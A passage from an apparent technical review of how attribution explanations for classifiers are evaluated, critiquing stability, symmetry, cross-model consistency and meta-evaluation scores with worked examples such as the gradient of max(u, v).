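
The generated images satisfy the definition only loosely. Kiourti and colleagues chose a large δ, using 5 for their example images. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 148, which would reduce a probability of 0.999 to 0.87. They also set no explicit limit ρ on distance and relied on the copies to keep the generated images close. The definition requires the logit to change by less than δ, but the training objective as printed penalises an image until its logit has fallen by at least δ, and does not penalise any further fall. In practice, the criterion is therefore not much stricter than requiring the same class.

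OSR ranked attribution methods in the same order on a well-trained network and a badly trained one for each dataset tested (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). The badly trained networks had seen the training data only once or twice. An older sensitivity measure's order changed on CIFAR-10, where it ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained network (83.9% accuracy) but fourth on the badly trained one (56.9%).

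The researchers see the constant ranking as evidence of objectivity, but the right ranking can depend on the model. The gradient is more stable than Shapley values for 2u + v, where it never changes, but Shapley values are far more stable for max(u, v) near the line u = v. A score that ranked the two methods in the same order on both models would be wrong for one of the models.

The ranking could also stay the same across networks because the score doesn't depend on the model. OSR doesn't rescale attributions, so a method that produces small numbers has an advantage on every network, and a constant explanation would always come first. Repeating the test on networks with random weights could check this. If the ranking still didn't change, it would probably reflect the methods' formulas and units more than anything the networks had learned.

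Separate evidence suggests that stability depends on the combination of model and method. *Position* (2026), a paper on explanation stability, measured how much attribution maps changed when researchers moved three chest X-ray classifiers from transfer learning to fine-tuning. All three had an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes) above 99%. With an attribution method called LayerCAM, the classifier InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.777. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 ranked higher and InceptionV3's score was 17.3% lower. This doesn't directly contradict the OSR result, because one method could outperform another on every model even if the two methods ranked the models differently. But it makes it risky to call a model or a method stable without naming the other.

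In the lending example, OSR gets the most important comparison wrong. Of the three alternatives, (0.49, 0.51) has the output closest to that of (0.51, 0.49), yet it is the only one where the gradient changes. Tightening δ to 0.01 would make the problem worse by excluding the two harmless comparisons and keeping this one. Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by how well attributions predicted the effect of removing features. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Such a trade-off could arise because two inputs can have the same score for different reasons, and OSR penalises a method for reporting the difference.

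### A similar internal representation

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary between two inputs if the model's behaviour differs. Because a network can reach the same class by activating different neurons, they examine the model's internals. In their illustration, a small network gives a group of nearby inputs the same class, but represents some of them internally more like inputs of the other class.

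Instead of excluding such inputs, they divide the change in the explanation by a measure of how much something else changed. Let R(a, b) be the relative change between two vectors, calculated by dividing the change in each entry by its original value and taking the length of the result. With h(x) for the internal representation and F(x) for the output logits, the three scores are

relative input stability = max R(e(x), e(x′)) / R(x, x′)

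relative representation stability = max R(e(x), e(x′)) / R(h(x), h(x′))

relative output stability = max R(e(x), e(x′)) / ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

The maximum covers nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, and a small minimum on the denominator prevents division by zero. Higher values mean lower stability, despite the scores' names. In 2026, Conti and colleagues still present these scores as the main answer to the older assumption that a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs.

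The formulas have no such protection in the numerator, so they can't be applied to the gradient (1, 0), which contains a zero. They can be applied to SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1, whose relative change between the inputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) is 0.32. The inputs' relative change is 0.057, so the input score is 5.7. If the representation is the two internal values v and u − v before the ReLU, it goes from (0.49, 0.02) to (0.51, −0.02), a relative change of 2.0, so the representation score is only 0.16. The output doesn't change, so the output score depends entirely on the minimum value, and is 324 with a minimum of 0.001.

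The representation score is therefore the most lenient here, which seems right because the ReLU unit switches off between the two inputs. But it would be just as lenient between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.53, 0.47), where u − v rises from 0.02 to 0.06 and the relative change is again 2.0. The unit stays on there, so there is much less reason for the explanation to change. The size of the change in u − v doesn't show whether the unit switches, which is what matters. Agarwal and colleagues likewise read their network's hidden layer before its ReLU units, where each value is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

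The result also depends on how the network computes its output. A program that computes (u + v + |u − v|)/2 has the internal values u + v = 1 and |u − v| = 0.02 at both inputs. Its representation doesn't change, so any change in the explanation gets a very poor score. That may be appropriate for explanations of the internal computation, but not for attributions such as Integrated Gradients, which depend only on the function being computed. A network could also contain units that have no effect on the output, and changes in those units would improve the score of a changing explanation for no good reason.

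Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random baseline on records of 1,000 German bank clients, 18,876 criminal defendants and 48,842 people in the Adult income dataset. They trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer on each dataset, then sampled 100 test inputs and made 50 slightly altered copies of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output scores, beating the others by 12.7% on average. The unadjusted stability scores gave a similar result, since SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs reduces the numerator of all three scores.

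They also derive an upper limit on relative input stability. If L₁ is the fastest rate at which the hidden layer can change with the input, the limit is

relative input stability < L₁ × (‖h(x)‖ / ‖x‖) × relative representation stability

In their experiments the limit always held, and it was on average 233% above the measured value. But it doesn't hold in general. In the SmoothGrad example, L₁ is 1.62 and the limit is 0.18, far below the actual value of 5.7. The proof treats the entry-by-entry relative change as a single relative change for the whole vector, ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖, and inverts the factor ‖x‖ / ‖h(x)‖. With both errors corrected, the result holds, and it means that if the hidden layer changes smoothly with the input, an explanation that is stable relative to the layer is also stable relative to the input.

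### The same reasons

A stability test would ideally compare inputs on which the model uses the same reasoning. Many tests try to find such inputs using what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Prediction Assumption, that similar decisions on similar inputs go with similar reasoning. The assumption also implies that explanations of dissimilar decisions should be dissimilar. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption because other researchers rely on it, but they don't endorse it. They note that it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since one counterexample is enough for a disproof.

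Such a disproof works only if similar decisions imply similar reasoning. Ju and colleagues doubt this, especially when the only evidence of similar decisions is a shared label. With two possible labels, a model whose reasoning was completely random would give two inputs the same label half the time.

It is difficult to test whether a model's reasoning changed, because attribution methods can't show this reliably when their own reliability is in question. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem by building a two-stage model. An extractor selects some of the words in a text, and a classifier makes the prediction from those words alone. If the selected words change, the classifier must be using different information, and we can see this without an attribution method.

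On SST-2, the film-review dataset, the extractor selected 20% of the words and the model reached 85.6% accuracy. The researchers then adapted TextFooler, a program that replaces words with close synonyms, usually to make a model change its prediction. They kept the prediction fixed and searched for the variant whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. They counted a word and its synonym as the same, so replacing a selected word did not by itself reduce the overlap.

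When the search could alter 10% of the words, 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences had a variant with the same label and no selected word in common with the original. At 20%, this rose to 50.5%. In a 20-word sentence, the classifier receives about four words, and replacing two to four words anywhere in the sentence often changed the entire selection.

They also measured overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for no shared words. On SST-2 it was 0.32 at 10% perturbation and 0.18 at 20%. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it was between 0.37 and 0.52. The scores are hard to compare across datasets because the MNLI extractor selected 40% of the words, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections would have an F1 of about 0.4 on MNLI and 0.2 on SST-2, so the lowest scores on both datasets were close to chance.

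This is good evidence that a classifier can give two sentences the same label for different reasons, even when the sentences mean nearly the same thing. It doesn't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect, because the search looked for the worst variant of each sentence. The model was also unusual, since most classifiers read every word. And even a model that selects different words may be following the same general rule. If a review contains both "awful" and "boring", the classifier could apply the rule "a negative word means a negative review" to either. Switching from one word to the other would change an explanation that lists the words used, but not one that states the rule.

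Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make stability tests fairer. One is to run them on models that have been made more robust, for example by training them on adversarial inputs. The other is to exclude low-confidence predictions, because a model's reasoning is more likely to be random when it is unsure. Making a model more robust changes it, so the test no longer evaluates explanations of the original model. Excluding low-confidence predictions may help with erratic predictions, but we can't tell from a model's confidence which reason produced a prediction. For example, in a review with two strongly negative words, either word alone might be enough to make the model confident.

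It is circular to treat two inputs as the same when the model's outputs on them have the same reasons, unless the model is built to reveal what it uses. To tell whether the reasons were the same, an evaluator would already need a trustworthy explanation of both outputs.

### Exact symmetry

For some models, mathematics can establish that certain changes to the input make no difference. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, study models whose output stays exactly the same under a set G of transformations, so that

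f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in G

If a model is built to ignore when a heartbeat recording starts, shifting the recording in time cannot change the model's diagnosis.

An explanation should respect the same symmetry, but that doesn't always mean staying the same. A list of the training examples that most influenced the diagnosis should not change, a property called invariance. An attribution should move with the signal, so that if an abnormal beat appears two seconds later, the high attributions should also appear two seconds later. This is called equivariance. With s for the cosine similarity between two explanations, the scores are

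invariance = average over g of s(e(gx), e(x))

equivariance = average over g of s(e(gx), g e(x))

A score of 1 is perfect. The second formula realigns the attribution before comparing it, which the FASS benchmark does not do for rotated and shifted images.

The function max(u, v) has an exact symmetry too, because swapping u and v never changes the output. The swap turns (0.51, 0.49) into (0.49, 0.51), so an equivariant attribution must also swap its two numbers. The gradient does exactly this, going from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and gets an equivariance of 1. The other stability tests penalise this flip, while the symmetry test requires it. Shapley values and SmoothGrad also score 1, but the constant explanation (0, 1) scores only 0.5, the average of 1 for leaving the input alone and 0 for swapping it. (The constant (0.5, 0.5) still gets full marks.)

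The symmetry test is more reliable than a comparison of outputs because it requires f(gx) = f(x) for every input. Equality at a single x implies nothing about the effects of small changes. If the equation holds everywhere, changing u slightly before the swap has the same effect as changing v slightly after it. For any transformation that only rearranges the features, the gradient must therefore be rearranged in the same way. If a method is supposed to compute the gradient but its results don't follow this rule, it contains an error.

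Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanations on heart recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and images. Their transformations included shifting the signal, reordering the atoms of a molecule and rotating images. Where there were too many transformations to try, as with molecules, they sampled 50 for each input. Some popular attribution methods failed even on exactly symmetric models. Gradient Shap and feature permutation failed because they compare the input with a random baseline, which generally isn't invariant under the transformations.

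A failure of this kind can come from the choice of baseline rather than a mistake in the attribution. Consider Integrated Gradients on max(u, v) with the baseline (0.4, 0). At (0.51, 0.49) it gives (0.11, 0), but at (0.49, 0.51) it gives about (0.086, 0.024) instead of the required (0, 0.11), and its equivariance is 0.64. Both attributions correctly divide the change in output from the baseline, but the comparison isn't symmetric because swapping the input's features doesn't swap the baseline's. With a baseline of (0, 0), the method scores 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore recommend baselines that the symmetry leaves unchanged, and prove that gradient-based and perturbation-based attributions are then equivariant for transformations that only rearrange features.

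Few models have useful exact symmetries, and the framework doesn't cover ordinary tables of data. The test's results change abruptly when a model is only nearly symmetric. When Crabbé and van der Schaar followed an image classifier through training, its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections while its gradients lost their equivariance. They warn against assuming that a method that passes the test on an exactly symmetric model will also pass on an approximately symmetric one, and hope for more robust attribution methods.

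When a model is only approximately symmetric, a low equivariance score may accurately reflect the model rather than a flaw in the explanation method, as with the other criteria. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000u) to max(u, v) changes the output by at most 0.001, but it can change the derivative with respect to u by as much as 1. The new function is still almost symmetric, but its correct gradient is not.

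*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) responds by training an image classifier so that transforming an image transforms its attributions in the same way. The paper argues that improving only the explanations would leave the model's inconsistent use of evidence in place. If the training works, more models will meet the criterion.

Even an exact symmetry between two inputs does not show that the model computes its output the same way for both. When u and v swap values in the lender's program, an attribution to the inputs should swap its two numbers, but an explanation of the internal steps should report that the ReLU unit contributed 0.02 at (0.51, 0.49) and nothing at (0.49, 0.51).

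## Scores that penalise an explanation for failing to change

Excluding pairs of inputs that a model treats differently, or dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model, avoids wrongly penalising correct explanations. Neither step changes the score of a constant explanation, such as one that always gives (0, 1) as the gradient of max(u, v).

To see why, write a stability score as the maximum or average, over some set of permitted pairs, of

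‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / g(x, x′)

where g is any positive quantity, such as 1, the distance between the inputs or the change in the model's representation. Filtering changes which pairs count, and dividing changes g. If e is constant, the numerator is 0 for every pair, so the score is 0 whatever the filter and whatever g, and 0 is the best possible score. The relative stability scores of Agarwal and colleagues have the same weakness, because their numerator is also the change in the explanation.

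A complete test also needs a penalty for staying the same when the model doesn't. If c(x, x′) is the correct amount of change, one such two-sided penalty is

| ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ − c(x, x′) |

For the gradient of max(u, v), c is 0 when both inputs lie on the same side of the line u = v and √2 when they lie on opposite sides. The constant explanation (0, 1) now gets a penalty of √2 for every pair that straddles the line, and the correct gradient gets none. But a method that is wrong everywhere, returning (0, 1) where u is larger and (1, 0) where v is larger, also gets no penalty. A two-sided test measures only how much an explanation changes, so a faithfulness score is still needed.

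Finding c is hard because anyone who knows it usually knows the correct explanations already. Agarwal and colleagues mention that the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input should ideally be close to 1. That target would penalise a constant explanation, but the ratio depends on the units of the attributions. Its correct value is also 0 for the gradient of 2u + v, which is constant. Crabbé and van der Schaar's equivariance score derives the required change from a known symmetry of the model, but few models have one. Most other researchers have used weaker assumptions about when an explanation should change.

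### Explanations that fail when the label fails

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied models that write an answer together with a sentence explaining it. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to do this for commonsense questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their test of robustness equivalence has four steps:

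1. Add random noise of variance σ² to the vectors that represent the input words.
2. Count how many of the model's answers change.
3. Measure the quality of the new explanations, which is how much they improve a second model's accuracy when it sees them alongside the question.
4. Repeat with more noise.

Wiegreffe and colleagues test whether a model's answers and explanations deteriorate at the same noise levels. If only one deteriorates, they conclude that the mechanisms producing the two can't be strongly associated. A model that gave the same sentence as its explanation for every input would fail this test, because the explanation's quality would stay the same while the answers got worse.

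T5 passed the test. On one set of commonsense questions, its accuracy fell most between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. One question asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave valid explanations in varying words. At 20, both the answer and the explanation became garbled. The test measures the quality of explanations instead of comparing their wording, so it sensibly does not penalise the rewording.

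The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the answer and the explanation come from the same corrupted input, so two unrelated mechanisms might also break down at about the same noise level. Adding the same noise to the inputs of two separately trained models, one for answers and one for explanations, would show how much agreement to expect by default. The quality measure was also negative before the researchers added any noise. On the same questions, T5's explanations lowered the second model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points.

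In a second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the words with the largest gradients for the answer and retrained the model. Explanation quality fell more than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation likewise made the answers worse. These results make it less likely that the model generates the explanation without using the evidence behind the answer, although two separate mechanisms could both depend on the same words. The researchers describe both tests as checks of necessary but not sufficient properties.

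### Sensitivity to the same parts of an image

Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, applies a similar idea to image classifiers. The parts of an image that most affect the prediction should also most affect the explanation. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of about 50 pixels.
2. Make 5,000 copies, each with about 80% of the patches masked at random.
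3. For each copy, record how close the model's confidence is to its original value, and how well the new attributions correlate in rank with the original ones.
4. For each patch, add up these two numbers over all the copies in which the patch is visible. This gives one map for the prediction and one for the explanation.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two maps.

The result, called Sensitivity Consistency, is 1 if both maps rank the patches in the same order and about 0 for random explanations. A constant explanation has a flat map, apart from chance differences in how often each patch was visible, so it should score poorly. An explanation that changes very little can score as well as one that changes a lot if its map orders the patches correctly.

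On MNIST, nearly all the methods averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012, and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, hardly better than random explanations. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, scored highest, at 0.351. The methods may be worse on harder images, but the test may also be worse on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has only about 20 patches, so a typical copy shows four of them, and the classifier never trained on such copies. Tan lists this as a limitation.

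Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of an ImageNet classifier. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM got relatively high ratings and also did well on Sensitivity Consistency. This agreement is at best indirect support for the score, since the ratings measure how convincing people find the explanations.

Some correct explanations stay the same when the output changes, contrary to the test's assumption. Setting u to 0 in 2u + v at (1, 1) lowers the output from 3 to 1, but the gradient is still (2, 1). The gradient map therefore varies no more than a meaningless constant map. The test suits attributions that divide up the output, such as gradient times input, much better than attributions that report rates of change.

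In another version of the test, Tan masks groups of the network's weights instead of patches of the image. On MNIST, the average scores ranged from 0.14 for Grad-CAM to 0.32 for Integrated Gradients. This version checks whether the prediction and the explanation depend on the same parts of the network. It can't check whether an explanation changes correctly between inputs, because the input stays the same. For example, a list of the features that matter most to a network overall would change with the weights, even though it is the same for every image.

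### Explanations from models that disagree

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) also keeps the image fixed and varies the model. An object can appear in different places in two photographs, so their attribution maps may highlight distant pixels even when the network relies on the same feature. Comparing two networks' maps of one photograph avoids this problem.

They split the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. They then compared each network's explanations of the images it had not seen with the other networks' explanations of the same images. Pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly form one group, which should have similar explanations. Pairs in which only one network was correct form another, which should have different explanations. They ignored pairs in which both were wrong. Relative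 consistency, or ReCo, measures how well a threshold γ on the distance between explanations separates the two groups:

ReCo = max over γ of (TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1)

Normally, TPR is the share of both-correct pairs whose distance is at or below the threshold, and TNR is the share of one-correct pairs whose distance is above it. The score is 1 when a threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A constant explanation scores 0 because every distance is 0, so no threshold can separate the groups.

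The paper's printed formulas for TPR and TNR instead divide by the number of all pairs on each side of the threshold, which can change the result greatly. Suppose there are 90 both-correct pairs and 10 one-correct pairs, and the largest distance belongs to a one-correct pair. With the threshold just below that distance, the usual rates are 1 and 0.1, so their sum minus 1 is 0.1. The printed formulas give 90/99 and 1, so the result is 0.91. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes ReCo as a maximal balanced accuracy, which requires the usual rates.

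On ImageNet, RISE had a ReCo of 0.59, the gradient 0.20 and SmoothGrad 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does, and found that the type of network made a large difference to ReCo.

| ReCo on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 1-Lipschitz network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
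| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

ReCo also fell when the researchers randomised some of a network's layers or trained it on partly shuffled labels, while a faithfulness score hardly changed. They conclude that faithfulness isn't enough for a trustworthy explanation. That is reasonable if trust includes trust in the model, but it means that a low ReCo may result from a flawed network, even when the explanation describes that network accurately.

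Two networks can also disagree while relying on the same evidence. If one lender approves applicants when max(u, v) is above 0.5 and another when it is above 0.52, they reach different decisions at (0.51, 0.49), but both decisions depend on u alone, so the explanations should match. Conversely, two networks can agree for different reasons, with one recognising a panda by its eyes and the other by its ears. Another problem is that Fel and colleagues define distance as 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation, so two exactly opposite rankings count as identical. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a distance of 0.

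Sorting pairs by whether a network was right is a crude way to decide how much its explanation should change. In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, a threshold-free score that measures how well distortions of the explanation align with distortions of the model. They argue that earlier tests neglect the geometry a network has learned, in which steps of equal size need not be equally significant. They applied the score to text, images and tables, and to explanations ranging from local linear models to sentences written by language models.

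When the distortions come from changing the input, good alignment means that the explanation changes with the model's behaviour from one input to another. An explanation that is the same for every input can still align well when the distortions come from changing the parameters, as in Tan's weight test.

### Two classes, one input

An evaluator can also keep the input and the model fixed and change the class being explained. The Random Logit test, which Sixt and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares a method's explanation of the predicted class with its explanation of another class chosen at random. High similarity counts against the method. An edge detector fails this test, as does any method that always returns the same explanation, because neither depends on the class.

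The test depends on different classes having different evidence, which isn't always the case. If the lender's score for "approve" is max(u, v) − 0.5 and its score for "refuse" is the negative of that, the gradients at (0.51, 0.49) are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Many attribution maps show only absolute values, which makes the two explanations identical. They are also correct, since u alone drives both scores at that point. Conversely, a method that returned fresh random noise for each class would pass easily.

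### Testing the scores themselves

A score that never reacts is useless, as is an explanation that never changes. Without known correct explanations, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) can't establish whether a score measures what it should, so MetaQuantus, their framework in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tests the score's reliability instead. A good score should barely move under minor perturbations, which leave the predicted class unchanged, and should react to disruptive ones, which change it.

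They perturb either the input, by adding noise to the image, or the model, by multiplying its weights by random numbers close to 1 (minor) or far from it (disruptive). After each perturbation, they explain the image again and recalculate the score. Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the results:

- **Distribution after minor changes:** the average p-value from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after.
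- **Distribution after disruption:** 1 minus that p-value.
- **Ranking after minor changes:** how often an explanation method keeps its place when the score ranks several methods.
- **Ranking after disruption:** how often the score gets worse.

The meta-consistency is the average of the four. Hedström and colleagues tested ten scores, two from each of five categories. The table gives their ImageNet results, averaged over the input and model tests.

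| Score | What it measures | Same rank after minor change | Worse after disruption | Meta-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparseness | Concentration on few features | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Complexity | Entropy of the attributions | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Match between attributions and output changes | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pixel-Flipping | Fall in output as pixels change | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
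| Pointing Game | Whether the top pixel is on the object | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of attribution on the object | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Random Logit | Similarity between two classes' explanations | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | Change when the weights are random | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest nearby change | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
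| Local Lipschitz estimate | Fastest nearby change | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

No score came close to 1. Across four image datasets, the robustness scores (the last two rows) and the randomisation scores (the two rows above them) were the best categories, and the complexity scores were the worst. The two scores based on the object's location responded poorly to disruption, probably because a large object receives much of the attribution whatever the explanation. Hedström and colleagues advise against relying on a single category.

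For comparison, a score that always returned 5 would have a meta-consistency of 0.5, because it would be perfect under minor changes and useless under disruption. A random number generator would get about 0.46, because p-values average 0.5 when there is no real difference and random rankings of the three methods in this test agree a third of the time. Faithfulness Correlation's average of 0.48 hides the fact that its rankings after minor changes were no more consistent than chance.

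The overall figure for max-sensitivity also obscures an odd result in one of the two disruptive tests. The score clearly changed but got worse in only 2% of cases, so most explanations scored as more stable after disruption than before.

### Controls with a known answer

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity with two controls chosen so that the correct score would be known in advance. The first was a decision tree trained on synthetic images of shapes, with an explanation computed directly from each input's path through the tree. Because this explanation is exact, they expected a sensitivity of 0, and both scores were 0.000. The second control used random noise as both the prediction and the explanation. They expected a sensitivity of 1, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity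 was 0.010. They concluded that both scores are unreliable.

The second result doesn't support such a strong verdict. Neither score has a maximum of 1, so nobody can call a value of 0.011 low without knowing the scale. If the explanations are independent standard normal noise, as the paper describes, two maps with only 100 pixels should be about 14 apart, so 0.011 suggests that the software rescaled the results or reused some of the noise. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the result to a rule that only counts nearby inputs with similar predictions, but their equations limit only the distance between inputs, not the predictions.

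The first control has the more basic problem that perfect accuracy doesn't imply a sensitivity of 0, since an exact explanation of a decision tree should change when the input crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Neither control includes a constant explanation, which would have immediately revealed the zero numerator.

### Deciding which changes are minor

MetaQuantus requires someone to decide in advance which changes are minor, and an unchanged class is a weak criterion. The lender approves both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.51, 0.49), so moving between them counts as minor, yet the max-sensitivity of the gradient should rise from 0 to 1.41. MetaQuantus would penalise the score for this correct change. The researchers used very small noise for minor changes, which makes such cases rarer.

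The rule for disruptive changes is harder to defend. If someone triples the lender's weights, the output becomes 3 × max(u, v) and the gradient at (0.51, 0.49) becomes (3, 0). This gradient is as faithful as before, so a good faithfulness score should not get worse. Fel and colleagues found that their faithfulness score held steady as they degraded a network, and they considered this correct, whereas MetaQuantus would count it as a failure to react.

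Every evaluation needs some prior decision of this kind, so needing one is not a good reason to reject a test. The framework in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* at least keeps the choice of comparisons separate from the assessment of the model's responses. MetaQuantus mixes the two, because it uses the model's response to classify the comparison. Testing a range of perturbation sizes would also show how much a verdict depends on the cutoff.

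Evaluators can use simple models to test scores without classifying any change as minor. With max(u, v), once the evaluator decides that the explanation is about the effect of small changes, the correct explanation follows from the formula. The table compares three explanations over the inputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), using infidelity for changes of 0.01 to one feature at a time. Lower values are better in every column.

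| Explanation | Change between the inputs | Two-sided penalty | Average infidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct gradient | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.00005 |
| Gradient with u and v swapped | 1.41 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Raw stability ranks the constant explanation first. The two-sided penalty penalises the constant explanation but does not distinguish the correct gradient from its reverse. Only infidelity ranks the correct gradient first without a tie. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say of their own controls, a score that fails such a simple case can be ruled out, but one that passes may still fail on a real network.

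## From one input to all inputs

People use "global evaluation" for two tasks. One is to test a single explanation that should hold for every input. The other is to score many local explanations, each at its own input, and summarise the scores in one number. Neither replaces local evaluation, because an explanation can do well overall and still be wrong about a particular input.

Suppose u and v are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Then u is larger in half of the inputs, and the average gradient of max(u, v) is (0.5, 0.5). This average is correct for the population, since raising every u by 0.001 would raise the average output by about 0.0005. But the gradient is (1, 0) where u is larger and (0, 1) where v is larger, so (0.5, 0.5) describes the model at almost no input.

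Averaging scores causes a similar problem. For example, the constant explanation (0, 1) is exactly right at nearly half of the inputs and identifies the wrong feature at the rest. Its average infidelity is about 0.00005 when the test lowers one feature at a time by 0.01. The constant explanation (0.5, 0.5) is wrong at every input, but its average infidelity on the same test is half as high because squaring penalises large errors more, so anyone choosing by the average would pick it.

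### Average attributions

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over the data to turn local attributions into a global one. Practitioners then tend to discard features with small averages. Using absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but a feature that strongly affects the output for a few inputs can still have a small average.

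Suppose a lender's risk score adds 1 for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, and 0.06 for renting a home, which half of them do. An applicant with a bankruptcy has a SHAP value of 0.99 for it, and everyone else has −0.01, so the average absolute value is about 0.02. For renting, the values are 0.03 and −0.03, so the average absolute value is 0.03. Renting therefore ranks above bankruptcy, although a bankruptcy raises an applicant's score far more.

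Even a single person's SHAP values depend on the rest of the population. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that they may represent average effects instead of the model's sensitivity at the input, which could mislead an analysis of patients who differ from the general population. With u and v evenly distributed, the SHAP values of max(u, v) at (0.8, 0.2) are 0.217 and −0.083. The value for v is negative because 0.2 is lower than most people's v, even though small changes to v at this input have no effect.

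As a compromise, *Regional Explanations* (2026) proposes dividing the inputs into cells and giving each input the feature importances computed over its whole cell. If the cells were the two sides of the line u = v, the average gradient in each cell would be correct for every input in it. If a cell straddled the line, its average would mix the gradients from both sides, and the problem would return.

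### Consistency and sufficiency across inputs

Dasgupta and colleagues define two scores for classifiers that have both a local and a global form. Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Sufficiency across inputs is the probability that an input to which an explanation applies gets the prediction that was explained, even if that input has a different explanation of its own. (The sufficiency of a rationale is a different score, which removes parts of one input.) For an input x, and x′ drawn at random from the data,

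consistency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

sufficiency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

The global scores are the averages of these local scores over all inputs.

In the landscape example, suppose 60 photographs get the prediction "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Another 40 also contain a zebra, but get the prediction "rainforest" with the explanation "contains dense trees". The zebra explanation has a consistency of 1, because all 60 photographs that received it got the same label. Its sufficiency is only 0.6, because 100 photographs contain a zebra and 60 of them are labelled "savannah".

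Giving every input the same explanation can produce high consistency when most predictions are the same. If 90% of inputs get one label and 10% get another, two random inputs share a label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This is an average of two very different local consistencies, 0.9 for inputs with the majority label and 0.1 for those with the minority label. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency is also the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses each label as often as it occurs with that explanation. Always guessing the most common label would be more accurate here, at 0.9.

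At the other extreme, an explanation that a method gives to only one input has a consistency of 1, because no other input shares it. No sample can verify this score. Dasgupta and colleagues compare a method that gives every input its own explanation with one that gives each explanation to two inputs with opposite predictions. If there are infinitely many inputs, a finite sample will almost certainly contain no such pair, so the two methods will look identical even though the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.5.

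### The scores of common methods

Some methods' scores follow from their definitions.

| Method | Consistency | Sufficiency across inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree explaining itself | 1 | 1 |
| Decision tree imitating another model | Higher when each leaf has mostly one prediction | Same as consistency |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | Depends on the rules | Average precision of the rules |
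| SHAP | 1 | Unclear when an explanation applies |
| LIME | Can be below 1 | Unclear when an explanation applies |
| Gradient | Can be below 1 | Unclear when an explanation applies |

SHAP has perfect consistency because its values always add up to the output minus a fixed average, so two inputs with the same SHAP values must have the same output. This doesn't show that the values are right, because a method that gave the whole difference to the first feature in the table would also have perfect consistency.

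Dasgupta and colleagues give a counterexample for LIME in which the model returns 1 if two numbers have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels, but LIME gives both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 on the second number and 0 on the first. LIME explains the class predicted for each input, so raising the second number supports "same sign" at one input and "different signs" at the other.

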